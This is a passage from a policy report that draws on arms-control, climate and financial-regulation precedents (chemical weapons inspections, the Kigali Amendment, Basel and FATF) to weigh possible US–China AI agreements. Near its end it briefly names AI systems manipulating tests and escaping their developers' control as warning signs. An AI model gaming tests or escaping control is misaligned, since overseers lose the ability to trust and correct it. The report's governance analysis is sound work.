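| Lists of chemicals by risk | Sweden, 1985 | Three lists, called schedules |
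| Inspection on demand | The US draft of 1984 and Britain's compromise of 1986 | No right to refuse an inspection, but limits on what inspectors see |
| Protection of secrets | France and the chemical industry | A separate annex on confidential information |

In May 1991 Bush announced that the United States would give up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the convention was in force. He also dropped the demand to keep a reserve until other countries had joined. The United States had just defeated Iraq, which had a large chemical arsenal, without using its own. His decision settled two of the main disputes in Geneva and removed the part of the 1990 agreement that most resembled the nuclear powers' privileges.

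That summer the United States backed away from inspections of any site at any time. Once the Soviet Union had accepted them, American agencies had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret military sites unrelated to chemical weapons. British trials had shown that a host country could protect such secrets and still give inspectors useful evidence, and this approach, called managed access, became part of the treaty. Australia circulated a full compromise draft in March 1992, and negotiators finished the text that September.

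### How inspectors enter a private plant

Companies tell their own government what they make or use, and the government passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A 1993 U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency guide for American companies explains the reporting thresholds, which are lowest for the most dangerous chemicals.

| Chemicals | Example | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
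| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: warfare agents and their last ingredients | Sarin | 100 grams | 100 grams |
| Schedule 2: possible agents and ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in ballpoint ink and one step from mustard gas | 1 tonne (less for some) | 10 tonnes (less for some) |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
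| Most other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes (30 with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes, from the treaty's fourth year |

A firm that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year therefore has to report it but gets no routine inspections. If it uses 12 tonnes, inspectors can visit up to twice a year. They compare the firm's records with its declaration and look for signs that the plant makes Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 2 plants usually have an agreement that specifies which areas inspectors may see and where they may take samples.

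The treaty's version of inspection on demand is the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can block a frivolous request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise the host cannot refuse the inspection, but it may negotiate over access for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, and they have up to 84 hours once inside.

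Managed access lets the host cover equipment, switch off computers and put away papers. The host can also limit laboratory tests to checking whether a sample contains a listed chemical. If a hangar holds a secret aircraft, the host can drape the aircraft in cloth while inspectors swab the floor and drains for traces of nerve agent. If the host keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way.

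As of 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection. A country that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused country can say it has been cleared. US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which weakens any American demand that other countries admit inspectors.

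### Why the chemical companies agreed

The main American trade association, whose members made about 90 per cent of the country's chemicals, endorsed the treaty in October 1987 and asked for protection of its trade secrets. Industry representatives from many countries supported a ban at a conference in Canberra in September 1989. Bernauer calls this a hard choice, because inspections would cost money and could expose valuable processes. But few companies made money from chemical weapons, and none wanted a reputation for helping Iraq. Companies also preferred a treaty that protected trade to a growing set of export controls.

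The treaty's trade rules later gave American companies a more direct reason to support it. Three years after the convention took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American companies would have lost sales if the Senate had refused to approve the treaty, so they lobbied for approval.

### Membership and destruction

Britain had wanted the convention to take effect only after every declared possessor of chemical weapons had ratified it. The final text instead required ratification by any 65 states, with the convention taking effect 180 days after the 65th. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, so the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. The US Senate approved it five days before then, and Russia ratified in November. Neither the United States nor Russia could block the treaty by delaying ratification, and the United States risked losing its place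 on the executive council if it stayed out.

In 1994 GAO named six governments outside the treaty that were suspected of having or developing chemical weapons: Egypt, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Libya joined in 2004, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013. The treaty had 193 members as of 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. Egypt says it will not join while Israel has nuclear weapons. Taiwan cannot join because the UN does not recognise it as a state.

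Members declared just over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. Arms Control Today's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* put Russia's arsenal at nearly 40,000 tonnes, which matches the Soviet declaration of 1989. Russia finished destroying it in September 2017, after several extensions of its original 2007 deadline. Luzin, in *Russia and its chemical weapons*, credits money from the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Canada. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023.

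### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the treaty after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013. The United States and Russia agreed on a disarmament plan after three days of talks in Geneva, and the OPCW and the UN Security Council adopted it within two weeks. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its programme. Investigators later blamed its air force for a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW. OPCW members created a new investigation team and, in 2021, suspended Syria's voting rights, but they could not force it to disclose the rest of its programme. Inspectors began to get real cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

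Russia's violations began with Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had secretly developed and that the declarations of 1989 left out. Work on them continued while diplomats negotiated the ban. Britain accused Russia of using one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, and OPCW tests confirmed the type of agent. Laboratories found another Novichok agent in the blood of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Washington has also accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies all of this.

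### Chemical plants and AI laboratories

The US–Soviet agreements contributed to a wider negotiation that was already well advanced. When the two governments agreed on something, such as their 1988 proposal on weapons plants, the other delegations could examine it and add it to the draft treaty, known as the rolling text. The US–China talks on AI have no comparable draft. If Washington and Beijing agreed on how to inspect a laboratory, someone would still have to start the wider negotiation, which is a reason to begin it before the bilateral talks finish.

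Domestic trial inspections are the easiest part to copy. Without a rival's consent, a government can send inspectors into an AI laboratory in its own country, record what they needed to see and what the company wanted to hide, and publish the lessons. West Germany's trial shows that such a trial can help a negotiation sooner than a bilateral programme that depends on good relations.

Managed access would be harder to transfer to AI. Inspectors can test a chemical plant for sarin without learning how it makes a pesticide, because the evidence and the trade secret are usually separate. At an AI laboratory, the evidence may be the secret itself, such as a training method or an unreleased model's abilities. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by using tests that give only a yes or no answer, for instance on whether a model helps with a particular kind of cyberattack. Chemical companies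 also had little to lose from the ban itself, while limits on frontier models would restrict AI companies' main product.

The weapons' low military value also made the bargain easier. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock before Bush offered it as a concession, and the Soviet Union had stopped production in 1987. Even so, both countries missed their destruction deadlines by a decade or more. Neither the United States nor China regards advanced AI as obsolete, so this precedent better supports agreements on particular uses that both would be willing to give up than general limits on capability.

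China's record under the convention is more encouraging. In the 1980s it was among the states that feared others would use inspections on demand to embarrass it or to spy. It still ratified the convention in April 1997, and international inspectors have since made hundreds of visits to Chinese sites, including many commercial chemical plants.

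## Refrigerant gases and climate: two US–China deals that led to UN agreements

The United States and China have twice made a climate deal that contributed to a global one. In June 2013 they agreed to work on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners, and in 2016 almost every government accepted a timetable for doing so. In November 2014 they announced targets for their greenhouse gas emissions, a year before the Paris Agreement. The United States has since left Paris twice. It still belongs to the HFC agreement, although it has loosened its own rules and stopped paying into the fund that helps poorer countries comply.

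### Sunnylands, June 2013

Companies adopted HFCs to replace older refrigerants that governments were phasing out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol because they destroy the ozone layer. HFCs do not harm ozone, but most trap hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 a group of island states proposed using the protocol to limit HFCs too. The United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal and kept renewing it.

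China, India and Brazil refused to open formal negotiations. They argued that gases harmless to ozone belonged under the 1992 UN climate convention, whose Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for developed countries. Chinese factories had also been earning money under Kyoto by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, and selling the resulting carbon credits, many of them to European companies. The European Union stopped accepting those credits in spring 2013.

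On 8 June 2013, at the Sunnylands estate in California, Obama and Xi ended the argument over where to negotiate on HFCs. Their agreement, published in the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together* (2013), is a single sentence with no target, date or funding. The two countries would use "the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol" to phase down HFCs, while governments continued to report HFC emissions under the climate convention. This gave the United States the forum it wanted and let China say that the climate convention still covered HFCs.

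Durwood Zaelke of IGSD, an environmental law institute in Washington, said the deal made a phase-down "all but inevitable". Achim Steiner, then head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), was more careful: according to UNEP, he said the signal was important as a confidence builder and important "if it paves the way to a universal agreement".

That September, the G20 summit adopted nearly the same wording. The White House's *United States, China, and Leaders of G-20 Countries Announce Historic Progress* lists India, Saudi Arabia and six guest countries among those that agreed. The G20 added the condition that any phase-down take account of which alternatives were affordable and technically feasible. In a second bilateral text, Obama and Xi called for a contact group, where parties to a treaty negotiate its wording.

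India had accepted the G20 sentence but continued to resist formal talks, which began only in November 2015, after India had put forward its own proposal. Delegates finished the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on 15 October 2016, after negotiating all night. Because of the Sunnylands sentence, they did not have to argue about which forum to use, but they still needed more than three years to settle which countries would make cuts, how large the cuts would be and who would pay for them.

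### What brought the other countries in

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F* sets out the amendment's separate timetables for four groups of countries. The percentages are cuts from each country's own baseline.

| Group | Freeze | Cuts | Final cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most developed countries | None | 10% in 2019, 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | None | 5% in 2020, 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
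| China and most developing countries | 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The amendment roughly fits Gilligan's argument that members of a treaty need not all accept the same obligation. The last group got more time because some substitutes work less well in very hot countries. Developed countries went first partly for a political reason and partly because, as IGSD (2016) explained, their early purchases would help lower the price of substitutes before developing countries had to buy them.

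The baselines were generous too, which postponed the effort and helped negotiators secure wide membership. For China's group, the baseline is average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of an earlier baseline for HCFCs, the older gases that HFCs were replacing. Suppose a country used 80 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and had an HCFC baseline of 40. Its HFC baseline is then 80 + 26 = 106, so the freeze lets its use grow by about a third. The 10 per cent cut in 2029 lowers the limit to about 95, and the limit doesn't fall below the country's starting use until 2035, when it drops to about 74.

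Governments count HFCs by their warming effect instead of their weight, which leaves companies some choice over how to comply. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-32 as 675. In principle, a manufacturer could cut its total by 53 per cent by replacing HFC-134a with the same weight of HFC-32.

Poorer countries could also get money from the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay for and which covers the agreed extra cost of switching to other gases. By October 2026 the fund had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

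The treaty text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), bans members from trading HFCs with non-members from 1 January 2033, provided that at least 70 parties have ratified by then. A country that was unsure in 2016 could therefore wait years without penalty. But the ban could influence investment long before 2033, because a chemical company planning a new factory had to consider whether it would still be able to export in the 2030s.

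This was easier because the Montreal Protocol already existed and every country belonged to it. Delegates did not have to create a secretariat, a fund, expert panels or reporting rules. They also required only 20 ratifications for the amendment to enter into force, so it took effect in January 2019 without the United States or China. China, which made a large majority of the world's HFCs according to NRDC's *China Accepts Kigali Amendment, Will Phase Down HFCs*, accepted it in 2021. Trump did not send it to the Senate during his first term, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

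World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. All but one of the developed countries met their first targets, and developing countries' use began to fall before their freeze took effect, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat calls a significant achievement. But developing countries' use peaked in 2022, the last year that counted towards most of their baselines, so part of the earlier rise may have been companies stocking up while doing so still raised their country's limit.

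### Beijing, November 2014

Carbon dioxide was much harder to negotiate. Most emissions came from burning fossil fuels, which every economy depended on. The climate convention also divided countries into a developed group, which had duties to cut emissions, and a developing group, which did not. China was in the developing group although it had become the largest emitter. The Copenhagen summit of 2009 ended without a binding treaty, partly because of this division.

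On 12 November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their national targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025. China intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, to try to do so earlier, and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. Neither country's targets were legally binding.

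The clearest trace of the announcement in the Paris Agreement is the phrase "in light of different national circumstances". Obama and Xi added it to the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which developing countries had long read as a fixed line between developed and developing countries. The added words allow a country's duties to change as it grows richer. Governments adopted the wording at their climate conference in Lima a month later and, with one small change, included it in the Paris Agreement. The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani has traced it through these texts.

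In a second US–China statement, in September 2015, the two presidents supported a common reporting system with flexibility for developing countries that need it because of limited capacity. The Paris Agreement has a similar provision, which replaced the separate reporting rules for rich and poor countries.

The main design of the Paris Agreement, in which each country chooses its own pledge, predated the Beijing announcement. The Copenhagen conference had moved towards such pledges, and in November 2013, a year before the announcement, a UN conference in Warsaw invited all countries to prepare them. Other countries also shaped the agreement. Island states and their allies secured the aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the French hosts spent much of 2015 finding out what each government could accept.

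Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, has credited the announcement with giving the Paris talks much of their momentum. Other governments could no longer use inaction by the two largest emitters as an excuse, and more than 180 countries had submitted pledges by the time the conference opened. Mitch McConnell, then about to become the Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. China's pledge was indeed modest, since many analysts already expected its emissions to peak around 2030. But the announcement helped the wider negotiation mainly because China accepted a public target alongside the United States, which made it hard for other large developing countries to defend the old division.

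It is impossible to say how much would have happened anyway. China had its own reasons to burn less coal, including severe air pollution in its cities, and might have offered a similar target without a summit. It is easier to show that the two countries influenced when the Paris Agreement took effect. The agreement first needed ratification by at least 55 parties that produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. The United States and China, which produced about 38 per cent, joined together on 3 September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

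### Two exits from Paris

The first Trump administration announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement as soon as the rules allowed. The United States left on 4 November 2020 and rejoined under Joe Biden on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The second Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) notification.

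This time Trump went further, ordering withdrawal in January 2026 from the climate convention itself, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reported that Rubio described the institutions the United States was leaving as redundant, wasteful or a threat to sovereignty, among other faults. The formal notice, which the United Nations (2026) circulated on 27 February, takes effect on 27 February 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) points out that only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. A later president would therefore have to rejoin both.

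The Paris Agreement has continued without the United States. China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions in September 2025, eight months after the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. But the 2014 bargain between the two countries has ended. It let each government tell its critics at home that the other was acting too, and now only China has a target under the agreement.

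### Why Kigali has lasted better

The United States was still a member of Kigali as of October 2026, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). This is partly because Kigali had a firmer legal basis in the United States than Paris did. Obama joined Paris on his own authority, and Trump could leave the same way. The Senate approved Kigali, and Congress had already written the phase-down into the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Trump signed in December 2020. That law would still require the cuts if he left Kigali.

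Congress passed that law because American companies wanted it. Some had developed and patented the next generation of refrigerants and would gain if the old ones were phased out. Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, adds that the companies still want to avoid losing foreign markets through Kigali's trade sanctions. The Paris Agreement has no comparable reward or penalty.

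American support has nevertheless weakened. According to Grist's *No, rolling back these environmental rules won't lower your grocery bill*, Trump announced looser refrigerant rules in May 2026 and said he would like to get rid of the law altogether. The limit for refrigerants in new supermarket systems had been 150 to 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. The new limit is 1,400 times until 2032, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration Rule*.

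California and other states sued over the rollback, as did trade associations for distributors and contractors. The law still cuts the supply of HFCs in steps, so letting shops use more of them raises the price. HARDI (2026), one of the associations, cites a government projection that prices will rise 12 to 24 per cent by 2029. A refrigeration company in Georgia sued for the opposite reason, arguing that the rollback did not go far enough, according to McKenna (2026) in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*.

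The fund may be the weak point, because a government can stay in a treaty and still withdraw the payments that persuaded others to join. Congress has halted American contributions, which used to provide a quarter of the fund's income. An expert panel put the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 approved $695 million, compared with $965 million for the previous three years. The money is shrinking as the obligations tighten, with India's group facing its freeze in 2028 and China's group its first cut in 2029.

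### Refrigerants and AI models

Sunnylands worked as a first step because the two presidents named the forum that would take over the issue. In their talks on AI, the US and China have not yet agreed on a forum. Beijing wants the talks to lead to the UN and Trump opposes global regulation, so a statement on AI like the one from June 2013 would have to resolve that disagreement. There is also no AI treaty with universal membership and its own fund that they could agree to amend.

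Another difference is that HFCs had substitutes. In 2016 a manufacturer could already replace them in many products with ammonia, propane or newer synthetic gases, and customers would hardly notice. A company told to stop training a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. The comparison works better for narrower rules. A rule requiring agents to run on isolated networks would resemble the refrigerant case if they could do the same work there. So would a rule requiring models to refuse to help with pathogens, if this barely affected their other uses.

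An AI agreement would also divide the industry, as the HFC rules did. Laboratories that had already paid for strong safeguards would gain from a rule that made their competitors pay for them too. But AI laboratories cannot be sure which of them a limit on capability would favour, whereas a chemical company with a patented refrigerant knew in advance that it would profit from the phase-down. The laboratories that expect to be ahead next year have the most to lose from such a limit.

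HFCs are also much easier to count. A limited number of factories make them, customs officers record shipments, and atmospheric measurements provide a check that no government controls. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11, a banned gas, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The check is imperfect. Reported emissions of HFC-23 still do not match the amounts in the air, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), but governments can at least see from the mismatch that some figures are wrong. An unreleased AI model leaves no such trace, and even its developer may not know what it can do until testers have worked with it for weeks.

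The trade limits and the fund would be simpler to copy. Advanced chips and access to the best models would take the place of refrigerants, and the limits would start late enough for hesitant governments to join first. Kigali's start date was about 16 years away, but one for AI would have to be much closer. The founders would also need to protect the agreement from their successors, and the American record on climate suggests that a domestic law that companies support does this better than a president's promise.

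## Bank capital and money laundering: small clubs whose rules spread without a treaty

In January 1987 bank regulators in the United States and Britain published a common way of measuring how much capital their banks held. Regulators from ten more countries joined them in adopting a revised version in July 1988. By the late 1990s more than a hundred countries applied it, although no government had signed a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, spread its rules against money laundering in a similar way. Countries outside the two groups adopted the rules partly because their banks needed to do business with banks inside them. Some proposals for AI would use the same kind of pressure, based on access to chips or advanced models instead of financial markets.

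### London and Washington, January 1987

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. It also limits how much the bank can lend. A bank that must hold $8 of capital for every $100 of loans can lend 12.5 times its capital. A rival that needs only $4 can lend 25 times its capital, so it can accept a thinner profit on each loan.

According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, in the early 1980s the nine largest American banks had lent the equivalent of 140 per cent of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then could not repay the loans. Congress agreed to give the International Monetary Fund (IMF) $8.4 billion to help with the crisis, but wanted higher capital requirements for banks in return. The banks objected that they already faced tough competition from Japanese banks, which operated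 under different rules. Congress responded by linking higher requirements at home to an international agreement.

Regulators already had a forum for this, the Basel Committee, where the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries had spent two years working on how to measure capital. The Americans and the British went ahead on their own and agreed on a proposal after three months of talks. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) expressed hope that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow. Hansard's *International banking supervision* records that Ian Stewart, a British minister, called the deal an important advance towards common international standards.

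The announcement put Japan in a difficult position, though it did not threaten anyone. Large international banks had to be in New York and London, and the new minimum was to apply to all banks in the United States and Britain. If Japan stayed out, its banks risked having to meet a standard there that Japanese regulators had not helped to write. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that other governments agreed only after the United States had used its financial market power to end the existing arrangement. By December the American bank regulators, the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve (1987), could announce a framework from 12 countries, including Japan.

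### What the wider group changed

The Basel Committee kept the method of the January proposal but changed many of its terms. The table compares the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) with the Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). A risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when regulators calculate how much capital a bank must hold against it.

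| | US–British proposal, January 1987 | Basel accord, July 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum capital | Figure to come later | 8% of risk-weighted assets, at least half of it core capital |
| Weight of a home mortgage | 100% | 50% |
| Weight of a three-year loan to a bank | 100% | 20% if the bank is in the OECD, otherwise 100% |
| Unrealised gains on shares | Not part of primary capital | 45% of the gain can count as supplementary capital |

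The capital a bank needs for a loan is the loan's size multiplied by its risk weight and then by 8 per cent. A $10 million loan to a company has a weight of 100 per cent, so the bank needs $800,000 of capital, at least $400,000 of it in shareholders' equity and published reserves. For $10 million of home mortgages, the bank needs $400,000 of capital. For a three-year loan of the same size to a bank in an OECD country, it needs $160,000.

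The rule on shares mattered most to Japanese banks, which had bought large stakes in other companies decades earlier and still recorded them at the original price. If a bank had paid 100 billion yen for shares now worth 300 billion, it could count 90 billion of the gain as capital, enough to support 1,125 billion yen of company loans if it also had enough core capital. If the shares fell to 150 billion, it could count only 22.5 billion, enough for about 281 billion yen of loans. Tokyo share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, so the concession that had helped Japanese banks meet the standard then made it harder for them to lend.

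Countries outside the OECD had no seat on the committee, and its risk weights favoured OECD members. Until South Korea joined the OECD in 1996, a three-year loan to a South Korean bank required five times as much capital as one to a Portuguese bank. Loans of a year or less to banks in any country had a weight of 20 per cent, which made short-term lending to poorer countries cheaper than long-term lending. Some economists later blamed this for part of the short-term debt that left several Asian countries exposed in the 1997 crisis.

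### From twelve countries to more than a hundred

The committee had no power to bind even its own members. Each country put the accord into effect through its own laws or regulations by the end of 1992. Karacadag and Taylor note in *Toward a New Global Banking Standard* that the accord originally applied only to internationally active banks based in the G10 countries. The committee also sent the text to regulators worldwide and encouraged them to adopt it.

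Other governments had several reasons to adopt it. A bank that could show a ratio of 8 per cent looked safer to lenders abroad, who knew the figure and could compare it across countries. Regulators in the big financial centres could also keep out foreign banks. Since 1991, American law has generally required the Federal Reserve to consider how well a foreign bank is supervised by its home authorities before allowing the bank to open a branch.

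The evidence that markets drove adoption is mixed. *Compliance with International Soft Law* examined 107 countries and found that market forces only partly explained their decisions. Democracies were consistently more likely to apply the accord. *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards* (Chey, 2007) disputes the market explanation for South Korea and Taiwan.

Adopting the accord also did not always make banks stronger. During Japan's banking crisis of the late 1990s, regulators let weak banks count expected future tax savings as capital, which kept their reported capital ratios up. Walter (2004), in *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards*, doubts that international institutions have much interest in exposing such failures in developing countries. The Basel Committee began its current programme of peer reviews only in 2012, 24 years after the accord.

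### Who gained from the accord

According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee's own account, members acted on bank capital because the main international banks were running short of it as risks grew, and because they wanted to end unequal competition between countries with different rules. On this view every country gained, since a large bank's failure can hurt other countries. Governments had set up the committee in 1974 after one such failure, that of the German bank Herstatt.

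Oatley and Nabors argue that domestic politics was the real motive. American politicians wanted to toughen the rules without handicapping American banks, so they pushed for an agreement that would impose costs on foreign competitors too. Oatley adds that each government could have protected its own depositors with national rules. Congress linked domestic and international requirements, which is good evidence for this account of American motives.

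It is less clear that foreign banks bore the cost. The rule on unrealised share gains, for instance, made the standard easier for Japanese banks to meet. Japan could no longer keep its old rules, but once inside the committee it obtained terms its banks could accept. A country under pressure to join a club may therefore do better by joining early and bargaining over the text.

The accord also changed how banks behaved. It required the same capital for a loan to a secure company as for one to a heavily indebted start-up, so the start-up, which paid more interest, became the more attractive borrower. Banks also repackaged good loans as securities that needed less capital, and kept the worse loans. Oatley reports a Federal Reserve estimate that these securities equalled more than a quarter of the assets of the ten largest American banks.

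The committee could amend details without sending a treaty back to legislatures, and it did so in 1991, 1995 and 1996. A full replacement took much longer. The committee proposed one in June 1999 and published the final version in June 2004, after disputes over whose banks would benefit. A training-compute threshold could need replacing much sooner.

### The Financial Action Task Force

G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, with 16 founding members. Its forty recommendations of 1990 asked governments to make money laundering a crime and to have banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF added rules on terrorist financing. The recommendations are not legally binding.

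Most countries take part through nine regional bodies, which apply the same standards in regions such as the Caribbean, eastern and southern Africa, and Asia and the Pacific. Together with the FATF's roughly 40 members, these bodies cover more than 200 countries and territories. This arrangement gave the FATF nearly worldwide reach while a much smaller group kept control of the standards.

FATF members review one another. A team of foreign experts reads a country's laws, visits for about two weeks, and interviews officials and bankers. It then grades the laws against each recommendation and, separately, how well the system works, for instance whether prosecutors win convictions. A country with poor grades usually has about a year to improve before the FATF considers putting it on a public list. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring.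 The FATF asks governments to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to the few countries on the "black list", which in 2025 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

### What listing does

The FATF's lists of uncooperative countries and territories seem to change laws. It named 23 in 2000 and 2001, and by October 2006 all had done enough to be removed. Some of those governments might have tightened their laws anyway. It is harder to show that the new laws reduced crime, because nobody has a reliable measure of how much money criminals launder.

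Listing can also lead investors and foreign banks to treat a country as a bigger risk, which hurts most where capital is already scarce. Banks may close the accounts of small foreign banks, charities and money-transfer firms because checking them costs more than their business is worth. Migrants' families may then pay more to receive money, although they had no part in writing or breaking the rules.

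Poor states also have fewer officials to prepare for a review. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial systems, and gave the least developed countries more time before it lists them.

Powerful countries have avoided the lists more easily. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it was never grey-listed. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, yet by late 2025 it had not put Russia on either list, despite repeated Ukrainian requests. The FATF decides by consensus, so a country with enough support among the members is hard to list.

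### Warning signs and brakes

In July 2026, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would share AI with participants that follow its rules, and he named financial standards as one model for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, develops the comparison further in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026). She prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model because private companies run both banking and AI and compete across borders. She proposes that panels of experts from government and industry judge companies and states by results. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the rest would face rising costs. She considers a US–China understanding essential but wants a wider group, such as the G20, to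 give it force.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than set a speed limit for AI. These signs could include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If they showed a dangerous capability arriving faster than the safeguards against it, each side would slow or pause specified work. Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training from the start. Both proposals assume that the parties distrust each other and so need ways to check on each other.

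Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Her aim is to make cheating so likely to come to light, and so costly, that complying becomes the better choice. In the simplest terms, cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be worth more than twice the gain if the chance of detection is one in two, and more than ten times the gain if it is one in ten. This is often possible in finance because a small country earns only modest fees from handling dirty money and loses a great deal if foreign banks cut it off. But a government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate everyone else would value the gain far above anything it could lose in trade. Wagman's scheme therefore works best for dangers that also leave the cheat worse off, such as a system that escapes its developer's control.

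A pause in AI development would also have to take effect much faster than financial enforcement does. The FATF reviews a country every several years and then gives it time to improve. A pause would be useful only if it began within weeks of the warning signs, when companies and governments would probably still be arguing about what the signs meant.

### What could replace access to banks

Four things could serve as the reward for following AI rules.

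| Access to | Who can withhold it | Hold over most countries | Hold over China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips | The United States and a few allies that make chips or chipmaking machines | Strong, but a delivered chip keeps working | Limited, since the best are already off limits |
| Rented cloud computing | Mainly American companies and their government | Strong, and the provider can switch it off | Some, if Chinese firms could rent legally |
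| Frontier models | American laboratories and their government | Moderate, weaker where free models are good enough | Weak, since China makes its own |
| Customers in large markets | The governments of those markets, acting together | Depends on how much their companies export | Moderate, for companies that want to sell abroad |

Cloud computing is the closest match to a bank account in New York, because a provider can immediately cut off a customer that breaks the rules, whereas a company that has bought chips keeps them. But the provider would have to know who its customer really was, much as the FATF expects of banks, and a company could still hide behind a subsidiary in another country.

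Washington has already shown that access to AI models can give it strong leverage. In June 2026 Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore access for some countries or companies, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* in The Straits Times. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* in Japan Today. Foreign banks put up with American rules partly because they had no substitute for the dollar, whereas AI customers can turn to Chinese models or build on freely available ones.

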